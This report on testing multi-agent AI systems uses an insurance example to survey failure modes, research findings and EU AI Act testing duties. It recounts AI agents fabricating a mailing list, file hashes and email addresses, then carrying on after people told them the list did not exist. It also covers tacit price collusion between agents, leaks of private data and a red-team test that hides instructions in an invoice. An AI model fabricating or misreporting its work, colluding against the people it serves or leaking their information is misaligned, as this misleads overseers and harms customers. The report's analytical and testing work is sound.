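# Testing requirements for multi-agent AI systems

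## Multi-agent AI systems and the ways they are tested

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it work through a task in a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define agents by this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, so a model that answers one prompt and stops does not count as an agent. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared their study for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026.

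The parts of an agent matter for testing because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists these parts. The model does the reasoning. Instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Tools let the agent search the web, write to a database or make a payment, and protocols fix the form in which it exchanges messages with tools and other agents. Controls restrict the agent through access limits, automatic checks on what it is about to do, and points where a human has to approve. Logs record what happened. Two agents built on the same model can therefore behave differently, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

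In an insurance system, for example, an intake agent reads a customer's claim form and extracts the policy number, incident date and amount claimed. An assessment agent compares these with the policy and works out what the insurer owes. A payment agent then sends the money. Splitting the work lets the insurer give each agent narrow permissions, so that only the payment agent can access the bank account.

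IMDA describes three simple ways of joining such agents. In a sequence, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so the claim moves from intake to assessment to payment. Under a supervisor, a fourth agent receives the claim and calls the three specialists as needed, much as it would call any other tool. In a swarm, the agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other. For example, the assessment agent might send an unreadable invoice back to intake while the payment agent checks the bank details. A sequence suits a fixed procedure and a swarm may suit an open-ended inquiry, though many real systems mix the patterns.

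Agents can form a system without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can edit, and they count two running copies of the same agent as two agents. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), from Tampere University in Finland, describes an experiment in which four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a data store, which the prompts presented as the agent's own scratch space. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation, and no prompt mentioned other agents. Whether a model coordinated depended on whether it wrote down its intermediate result and then looked at the store again. Whether it looked again depended on one ordinary sentence in the prompt, which told the agent to check its workspace before submitting.

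Testers care about these links because of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that no agent shows when tested alone. IMDA attributes this partly to the number of possible outcomes, which grows exponentially with the number of agents because each may respond in several ways to what the others did. With four possible responses per agent, three agents produce 64 combinations and ten produce more than a million. Testing each agent separately covers almost none of these combinations.

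### Who is able to run a test

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents. This report calls the settings single, federated and open governance. The setting largely determines whether anyone can test the whole system.

Under single governance, one organisation runs every agent. For example, an insurer that owns the intake, assessment and payment agents can copy all three into a sandbox, where nothing they do reaches a real customer or bank, and run claims through them as often as its budget allows. It needs nobody's permission, and it knows how each agent works.

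In federated governance, several organisations run agents under shared rules. For example, a car repairer's agent might send quotes to an insurer's assessment agent under a contract. To the insurer, the repairer's agent is a counterparty agent, meaning one on the other side of the interaction, and the insurer cannot inspect it or copy it into a sandbox. Testing the interaction properly requires joint testing, in which both firms place their agents in a shared environment. The agreement has to require this, and someone has to provide the environment. Otherwise, the insurer can build stand-ins for the repairer's agent, perhaps from copies of its own, but the results are then only as good as the insurer's guesses about how the repairer's agent behaves.

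In open governance, agents interact without a common authority. For example, a claimant's personal assistant, built by a developer unknown to the insurer, might file an insurance claim. No one has the authority to convene the parties for a test, the set of possible counterparties is open-ended, and the agents in use keep changing. The insurer can still test its own agents by attacking them as a hostile outsider would and checking whether they withstand the attacks.

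The loss of information also changes what a test can measure. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (whether an agent can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to do it in real use). A firm that knows every agent in the system can test propensity. The less a firm knows about the other side, the more it has to rely on asking what its own agents could do at worst.

A firm's setting depends on where it deploys its system, so the firm can choose a setting without realizing it. The insurer may have built its intake agent for human customers and classified the whole system as single governance. If a customer uses an AI assistant to talk to the intake agent, the system then includes a fourth agent, which the insurer has not tested and does not control. The insurer also has no reliable way to make that assistant identify itself as an AI.

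### How common these systems are

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare in mid-2026. Most organisations had several agents but were not building systems that explicitly connected them. Some customer-service systems passed a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but usually in a single hand-off, with the full context attached and only one agent active at a time. The main exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent splits a programming job into pieces and starts worker agents to do them in parallel.

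It was even rarer for agents from different firms to deal with one another. Pactum's agents, for instance, negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but humans still negotiated for the suppliers. The study presents this only as a snapshot from a small sample (it thanks ten people for advice on industry practice).

It also seems to clash with IMDA, which wrote a few months earlier that agentic systems commonly have several agents working together. The disagreement is probably about what counts as multi-agent, since IMDA's sequential pattern includes the one-way hand-offs that Reid and colleagues regard as barely multi-agent. Definitions also differ in the evidence from later in the year. Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama (2026), in *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, report from interviews with 25 organisations in 11 countries that "agentic AI" is moving quickly beyond pilot projects. They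 define the term as several coordinated agents, whereas IMDA's definition allows for one or many. But their opening examples, such as an agent that sorts a government department's correspondence, could easily be single agents, so their finding does not show how many connected systems are in use.

OECD's working paper *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 organisations. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, and many let agents run only up to a checkpoint where a person reviews the work. According to a Korean-language summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), the researchers approached 74 organisations, and nine of the 25 that agreed were Japanese. The findings are good evidence of how careful adopters think, but not of how many adopters there are.

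Surveys also suggest that multi-agent systems are rare. In Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agentic AI, but only a small minority had it in meaningful production, and multi-agent systems at scale were "rarer still". SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks’ State of AI Agents 2026* reports that use of multi-agent workflows among customers of the data company Databricks grew by 327% in four months, but does not give the starting level. Only 19% of organisations in the same data had deployed any agents, so multi-agent use can be growing fast and still be rare. An older survey, Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), found that 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage workflows, but one agent can carry out many stages, so this figure does not show how many used multi-agent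 systems.

The largest multi-agent systems have clearly grown. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a research paper from November, describes a coding project that ran sixteen agents in parallel and a commercial system, Kimi's Agent Swarm, that went from a hundred sub-agents in one version to three hundred in the next. Outside such work, there may be little incentive to use multiple agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, cites a 2025 study that tested seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and often found minimal gains over a single agent. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result may not hold for current ones. Still, Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, found companies such as Adobe and Salesforce moving towards fewer, more targeted deployments.

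The Australian finding still holds for most firms in light of the later evidence, but those firms may still have something to test. Reid and colleagues point out that productivity agents working for different employees can already interact in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Given the Tampere result, a company may have a multi-agent system that nobody designed or listed.

### Kinds of test

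People use the word "test" for several activities that support quite different conclusions.

A single-agent test scores one agent's work in isolation. The insurer might give the assessment agent a few hundred old claims with known correct outcomes and count its errors. IMDA's baseline for these tests covers how accurately the agent does a task, whether it follows policy and whether it uses its tools properly.

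A system-level test runs the assembled agents with their tools and shared environment, in the configuration the firm plans to deploy. The tester submits claims and compares the resulting payments with what the customers originally asked for, a check that perhaps no single agent in the chain has made. The test also has to run long enough, because emergent failures often need several rounds of interaction to develop, as Reid and colleagues stress. A set of one-off questions will generally miss them.

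A conformance test checks that a component follows a specified protocol or interface. For example, it can check that the intake agent's message contains a claim number, a policy number, an incident date and an amount, each in the agreed format. These tests are popular because a computer can do such checks instantly and they take little effort to run. They are also narrow, since two firms can agree on a field called "deadline" and pass every conformance test while meaning different things by it.

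In a red-team exercise, people try to make the system fail. They might hide instructions to the assessment agent in a scanned invoice, or pose as a dishonest repairer. They can also take the place of the agent's own model and try to get around the agent's restrictions. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these attackers did not find one in the time they had.

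An audit examines records and controls, usually against a stated criterion and often after the event. One of IMDA's case studies describes Dayos, a business-software company whose agent handles routine IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. This audit can find mistakes that never occurred in a sandbox, but only after the agent has made them. The delay is tolerable here because Dayos lets the agent act without an engineer only when the action can be reversed.

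### Kinds of rule

Whether a firm has to do any of this depends on the sort of document that asks for it.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, and regulators to whom they give the power | An authority can order changes, impose fines or restrict the product |
| Government guidance | Ministries and public agencies | No penalty in itself, though a regulator or court may look to it when judging whether a firm took reasonable care |
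| Technical standard | Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC | Nothing, unless a law or contract makes the standard compulsory |
| Private certification | Companies and industry groups | No certificate, and perhaps the loss of a customer or insurer that asks for one |

The distinction between voluntary standards and legal requirements is not always clear. In the European Union, a firm that follows a harmonised standard, one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law the standard supports, which gives a voluntary document considerable legal weight. The word "mandatory" can also mislead. Reid and colleagues note that keeping a log of the full chain of agents' actions is a "mandatory" practice in AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. This requirement applies only to firms that want to meet AIUC-1.

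IMDA's framework is official guidance rather than a binding requirement. It collects what the agency considers good practice. The agency revised it after comments from more than 60 companies and invites further comments. The Australian study has less official force. It has a government department's name on the cover, but it makes no policy recommendations, and a disclaimer states that it does not commit the government to anything.

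The insurer needs to know what it must test, who can run the test when no one controls every part, and how well a pass would predict the system's handling of the following month's claims. The test could cover each agent separately, the three together, or the three together with whatever agents customers and repairers bring.

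## How safe agents can form an unsafe system

The insurer's intake, assessment and payment agents can each pass their own tests but together pay the wrong amount. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may harm each other's interests (conflict), and agents may cooperate where the public needs them to compete (collusion). The survey also lists seven risk factors, including unequal information and feedback that destabilises the whole group. An insurer that runs every agent itself mostly faces miscoordination. Conflict and collusion become more likely once repairers bring their own agents.

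Much later research uses the list of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). This study, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites, covers seven frameworks, which are open-source software packages for running several agents together. Six of these systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks, though the benchmarks differed. Annotators read records of the runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure. In the current version, which covers 1,642 runs, about 44% of the failures concern the system's design, such as an agent that ignores its task or does not know when to stop. About 32% arise between agents, for example when one withholds information or ignores what another sent. The other 24% or so concern checking the result.

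Those shares are less precise than they look. Three annotators at first agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote the definitions, they reached 0.88, but on only 15 runs. An automated judge built on OpenAI's o1 model then agreed with the experts at 0.77. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds applied categories derived from the same list and reached 0.62 when they picked the main category. The list is a good guide to what a tester should look for, but it is weak evidence of how often each failure happens.

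### Misread handoffs

A handoff fails when the receiving agent interprets a message differently than the sending agent intended. Suppose the intake agent records the customer's own estimate as "amount: 4,000", and the assessment agent treats the figure as a repairer's quote and approves it. Both agents followed their instructions, and the message would pass a conformance test.

Agents working together often fail because one of them doesn't ask a question it needs to ask. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorts failed runs on puzzles that agents had to solve together. In one group of 109 cases, an agent made a move in a cube puzzle without confirming the layout. In another group of 64, an agent gave an incorrect count without confirming it. Human experts found these failures hard to label. Their agreement on whether an agent had properly grounded its statements was only about 0.4, so a tester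 who relies on such judgements should probably use more than one rater.

Handoffs between organisations are harder to score because the agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures in this setting with Cemri's list and finds some with no counterpart there, because they require private information or separate principals (the people or firms an agent acts for). Other behaviours that count as failures within one organisation can be correct between organisations. An intake agent that withholds the customer's policy limit from the assessment agent has failed, but an insurer's agent is doing its job when it withholds the most the insurer would pay from a repairer's agent. The tester therefore has to decide who should know what before reading the transcript.

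These failures are also easy to miss. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal. A system may therefore send a wrong payment without anything crashing.

### Errors passed downstream

Once the wrong figure has entered the chain, later agents may simply build on it. Suppose a claim passes through five agents in sequence. Each is right 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and no agent corrects another's mistake. The claim comes out right only if all five agents get it right:

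0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

The chain is right about 90% of the time. On 1,000 claims a day, it makes 96 mistakes, compared with 20 for any one agent. For the whole chain to be right 98% of the time, each agent would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

Real chains can be more or less accurate than this. If all five agents fail on the same difficult claims, accuracy stays closer to 98%. A later agent may also fix an error or spoil a correct answer. Even a low rate of spoiling can outweigh the fixes, because most claims are right when they reach the end. A final checker that fixed half of the wrong claims but spoiled 6% of the right ones would lower overall accuracy to 89.8%.

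*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured both repair and harm in a three-agent pipeline. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor sees that answer and solves the question, and a critic gives the final answer. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet (3.5 according to the paper's method section, 4 according to its results).

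Gemini alone answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly. When GPT-4o took the last step after two Gemini stages in a simple chain, the score fell to 71.7%, close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o scored alone. All three simple chains that ended with Gemini scored 99.2%, whichever models came before it. On these questions, the last agent largely determined the result, even when the earlier agents were more accurate.

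Barrak then added a structured handoff, which checks each agent's output and passes it on in a consistent format. The score of the chain that had reached 71.7% rose to 98.4%. With the handoff in place, most of the errors that reached the final output came from the planner. The same model also behaved differently in different roles. Claude had a repair rate of 10% and a harm rate of 0.25% as executor, but 3% and 1.9% as critic. The insurer therefore can't assume that a model that assesses claims well will also check them well.

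Barrak concludes that unstructured chains degrade performance, though some of the results show the opposite. A simple chain of three Claude stages scored 89% on a set of exam questions, while Claude alone scored 58%. The effect seems to depend heavily on the type of task. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a Google Research evaluation of 180 agent configurations, in which coordination improved performance by up to 81% on tasks that split into parallel parts and reduced it by 39–70% on sequential reasoning.

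A chain of agents can also become more confident without gaining any evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that forecast the outcome of a prediction market. The later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found anything substantial.

### False agreement

An obvious remedy is to give several agents the same job and let them vote. Suppose three agents decide whether to pay a claim, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two agents err or if all three do. With independent errors, the probability is:

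3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three agents are each wrong about 10% of claims and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all three agents fail on the same claims and the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, so the two extra agents add expense without improving accuracy. Voting can even do worse than a single agent. If errors always occurred in exactly two of the three agents, the vote would be wrong 15% of the time.

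*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' errors are, using more than 350 models. In a set of 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

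The 60% figure can't go directly into the voting calculation because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may also come from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the study traced some of this agreement to flaws in the test. Still, Kim's results make it a poor default to assume that models err independently, and an insurer that buys three models from three companies may get much less protection than it expects.

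The models in those datasets answered separately. When agents discuss a question, they can also talk each other out of correct answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ran 7,300 tasks with models whose weights anyone can download, from a small Llama to GPT-OSS-120B. It examined 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended with the wrong answer, and compared them with 500 that succeeded.

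Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the failures and the successes, but agents agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. They also persisted with a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes, though part of that gap is unavoidable because a group that keeps a wrong framing will rarely reach the right answer. Groups whose initial majority was wrong stayed wrong about twice as often as they recovered. Raising the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on questions that required several facts.

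Factors other than evidence can sway a group of agents. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a deciding agent became less accurate as more peers opposed it, as those peers became more capable, and as their arguments grew longer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that models followed a speaker more when peers endorsed that speaker or when the speaker was described as influential. A dishonest repairer could try to exploit this by having its agent present itself as a senior assessor.

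One persuasive agent may be enough to lead a system to a wrong answer. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one agent defended a true answer and another a false one before a judge built on the same model. The judge could choose the false answer with high confidence, though the experiment covered only five small open models. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* found a similar pattern with more recent models. Grok-4.20-Fast, one of the less accurate models in the debate, revised its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases, while its arguments changed a Qwen model's verdict 324 times.

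### Drift of shared beliefs

A false statement can outlast the conversation in which it arose if an agent stores it in memory. Other agents may later read it as fact, act on it, and copy it into their own notes.

The AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, is an unusually detailed example. Its agents each have a computer and share a group chat that human visitors can join. In May 2025 they set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue and made up a budget and a phone. It later made up a mailing list of 93 people, for no apparent reason, and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

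All four agents, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, then tried to recover the contacts. They searched for four days. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but they went on looking. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, adds that o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. These are fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file's contents, so a file that does not exist cannot have one. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summary, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.)

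Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox. The result contained the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Sonnet did something similar and included three venue contacts, while o3 added some local media outlets. The agents accepted only after these attempts that there had never been a list.

The agents shared another false belief, that their sign-up form had lost responses. An organiser later had to correct them, and thought that one agent had hallucinated the loss "and then you all recorded it to your memory". The agents also failed to use accurate information that was available to them. Two days before the event, they believed that nobody had confirmed, until Opus opened the form and found eight real sign-ups. In the end, 23 people came.

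This episode shows how each agent's response can make an error harder to remove. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because it is a single case with 2025 models, in a chat where visitors could distract the agents. AI Digest suspects that o3 invented more than the others, while the others tended to take statements at face value and save them. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, which also draws on the AI Village, explains why the error lasts. Within a session, an agent can often check a claim against its log of actions. After several rounds of summarising, the next agent inherits the conclusion without the evidence. In the same way, a guess in the insurer's system that a certain repairer overcharges could come to be treated as fact.

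### Leaks between contexts

An agent may need information for one task that it should not reveal in another. For example, the assessment agent might read a customer's medical notes to settle an injury claim. A repairer's agent then asks why payment for the car is late, and the assessment agent replies that the insurer is still reviewing the driver's back injury. The reply is accurate and helpful, but the repairer has no right to know about the injury.

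The closest evidence concerns one agent that serves several users. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), privacy fell between the first and last turn for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, while the agents' usefulness rose. When users disclosed only some of their constraints, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 arranged a successful meeting fell from 66% to 59%, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar declines. A test that rewards only finished tasks could therefore favour agents that leak information. With more agents, information can spread to more places, though this experiment did not measure how much worse that makes the problem.

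### Tacit price coordination

In some failures, every agent does what its owner asked. Suppose two repair shops let agents set their prices, and each agent can see the other's price. A repair costs either shop £400. At a price of £500, the shops split an insurer's ten jobs a day, and each makes £500 in profit. If one agent cuts its price to £490, its shop might win all ten jobs. But if the other agent matches the cut within minutes, the shops split the work again and each makes only £450. An agent that seeks profit can learn to leave prices high. The insurer then pays more, even if the agents never exchange a message or make an agreement.

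Testing either agent alone could easily miss this behaviour, because it depends on how the other agent responds. The problem also predates language models. Hammond and colleagues include algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations in their case studies.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, which reports the Tampere experiment on arithmetic tasks, shows that language models vary widely in how often they coordinate without instructions. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 4 of 50 in the replication, while the lower-tier Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 50. A firm therefore can't predict this behaviour from how advanced a model is, and changing the model may change it completely.

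### Many agents reacting alike at once

Agents can also cause harm together without interacting. If thousands of them use similar models and receive the same signal, they may all act the same way at once. Their actions change the environment, which can trigger another round of actions, as happened with automated trading in the Flash Crash of 2010. In the insurer's case, a storm warning might prompt thousands of customers' assistants to file claims within a minute. The insurer's own agents might fail under that load even if each can handle a single claim perfectly.

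Kim and colleagues simulated a slower version of this problem in hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of that gap is reasonable, since sensible employers would also agree to reject clearly unsuitable applicants. But a firm that tested only its own hiring agent could not see that the same people were being rejected everywhere.

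### Whether better models will remove these failures

Many of these failures start with a mistake by one agent, and better models make fewer mistakes. o3 made up the mailing list, and AI Digest thinks the venue search would have gone better with a Claude model in charge. In the five-agent chain, raising each agent's accuracy from 98% to 99.9% would raise the whole chain's accuracy to 99.5%. Cemri's own figures partly support this argument, because the largest group of failures includes ignoring the task and repeating steps, which an agent can do on its own.

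Later studies also give it some support. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the conformity in peer-pressure benchmarks appears even without a speaker, which suggests a weakness in the individual model. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri's categories to newer models and found lower failure rates for Gemini 3 Flash than for GPT-OSS-120B. It also found that Gemini often repeated steps in successful runs, so some behaviour in those categories may be harmless. Its overall percentages are identical to Cemri's, so it does not independently replicate them.

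Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough, because capable people also fail in badly designed organisations. When they changed the agents' roles and the structure of the system, one framework, ChatDev, improved by 15.6%, but many failures remained. This result shows the limits of those particular fixes, but it is weak evidence about how a much stronger model would perform.

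The AI Village offers a small test of the argument. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Three of the models were newer than the Sonnet that made the empty file. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and the agents had made up most of the addresses. The newer models had not solved the problem, but stronger ones have since replaced them.

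Pitre's comparison is better evidence against the argument, because reasoning errors were equally common in debates that succeeded and debates that failed. The debates differed in whether the group recovered from those errors. The comparison used open-weight models, though, and the 2026 follow-ups have mostly not tested teams of the strongest models in the same way. The shared-memory experiment did include GPT-6 Astra, which coordinated every time.

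I expect better models to help most with errors passed down a chain, and with handoffs where an agent should have asked a question. I expect them to help much less with tacit price coordination, because a more capable agent may be better at keeping prices high. Majority voting could even become less accurate. Suppose the insurer starts with three different models, each wrong on 10% of claims, with independent errors. It replaces them with three copies of a better model, which are wrong on only 4% of claims but always on the same ones. Each agent now scores better on its own test, but the vote's error rate rises from 2.8% to 4%.

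## What European Union law requires

European Union law can require a firm to look for these failures only if the law's testing duties cover the agents together. The main law is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and does not define "agent". Its testing duties apply to companies that provide high-risk AI systems or the most capable general-purpose models.

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for a use in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The provider has to test the system under Article 9 and make it robust under Article 15. A general-purpose model may count as having "systemic risk" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and its provider then has to evaluate it under Article 55. Companies that only use a high-risk system are called deployers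 and have lighter duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that logging and monitoring are the only deployer duties that bear on how well the system performs. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the deployer often chooses an agent's tools and permissions.

### Which duties apply now

In December 2026, Article 55 is the only one of these testing duties in force. It belongs to Chapter V of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them in July. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists late technical standards and late national authorities as the main reasons for the delay.

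| Rule | Whom it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55: evaluate the model | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50: tell people that they are dealing with AI | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 9 and 15, for uses in Annex III | Providers of recruitment systems, for example | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
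| Articles 9 and 15, for regulated products | Providers of AI safety components, for example | Binding from 2 August 2028 |
| Code of Practice | Model providers that sign it | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| Guidelines on what counts as high-risk | Providers and authorities | Draft published May 2026 |
| Harmonised standards | Providers of high-risk systems | Drafts in early 2026 |

Some systems will be exempt from the postponed duties even after those dates. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. For agents, the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant change, which the Omnibus does not specify.

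### Whether a group of agents is one system

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can work with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. A single agent clearly meets this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary.

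The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy". *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that this misunderstands the technology because autonomy does not come in levels. The objection matters little for which agents the Act covers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reads the phrase as including every agent, from one that needs approval for each action to one that needs none.

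It is harder to tell where one system ends and the next begins. Suppose a provider sets a maximum error rate of 1%, and each of its three agents gets 1% of cases wrong. If each agent is a separate system, all three pass. If they are a single system in which they work as a chain, with independent errors that no agent corrects, the system gets 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of cases wrong and fails.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 favour the stricter reading. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports that the draft treats a configuration of several modules as one system when they combine to influence a high-risk decision, and that it expressly includes agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a hiring tool into parts that each look harmless. But Nugteren, a policy fellow at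 the Quebec AI institute Mila who also works at Microsoft AI, points out that the draft covers only configurations with a shared high-risk purpose. Agents under separate control may cause harm together without sharing such a purpose.

The same draft also makes it harder to disclaim high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. Many firms may struggle to classify their agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 AI uses in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%, although the study dates from March 2023, before the Act's text was final.

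### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Article 9 contains the Act's most specific testing duty: "Testing shall be carried out against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (European Commission, *Article 9*). These must suit the system's intended purpose, and the provider must finish the testing before putting the system on the market.

A tester chooses a metric, which is the outcome to count, and a probabilistic threshold, which is the highest acceptable rate of that outcome. For example, the provider of a hiring system might want 95% confidence that the system wrongly rejects at most 1% of qualified applicants. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no wrong rejections among *n* qualified applicants would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The provider therefore needs to test the system on 299 qualified applicants and find no wrong rejections. A test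 plan that allows one wrong rejection needs 473 applicants.

The provider has to set the threshold before testing, so it can't choose a number based on the system's results. But the provider still chooses the number, so another provider could tolerate 5% and call that appropriate, and an authority would have to show that the threshold was wrong.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to identify "reasonably foreseeable risks", which can include risks from interactions with outside agents. Nugteren argues that no provider can test its agent against every possible partner, but that common protocols for linking agents make it less and less credible to call such encounters unforeseeable. Nugteren therefore proposes official guidance that asks providers to test typical situations, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and counterparties with different goals. The Act names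 no such situations.

Article 9 has two important limits. It covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a business's purely financial loss probably falls outside it. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 9 therefore deals poorly with harms from emergent behaviour that the provider did not anticipate. They are probably right about behaviour that nobody could have predicted. But a provider can often limit the damage without predicting exactly what a counterparty will do, for instance by capping what its agent may agree to or by sending unusual offers to a person. Those are design choices, so the risks they reduce can still fall under Article 9.

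The Omnibus also gives some firms better access for testing. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then disclose known failure modes and grant targeted technical access, including for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. These rules would help a company that builds a hiring tool from another firm's agent, but they give nobody a right to test a counterparty's agent.

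### Robustness against other systems

Article 15 comes closest to mentioning multi-agent systems. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems" (European Commission, *Article 15*). An agent that the system deals with is another system, so the provision seems to cover garbled or misleading messages from it. Gardhouse and colleagues think the provision may require providers to make agents resilient in multi-agent settings.

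Article 15 fits some of the failures better than others. A misread handoff is an inconsistency within the system, but when two agents tacitly coordinate prices, neither has made an error. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the remedies the article lists, backups and fail-safe plans, are better suited to a component that breaks down than to an agent that pursues its goal in an unintended way.

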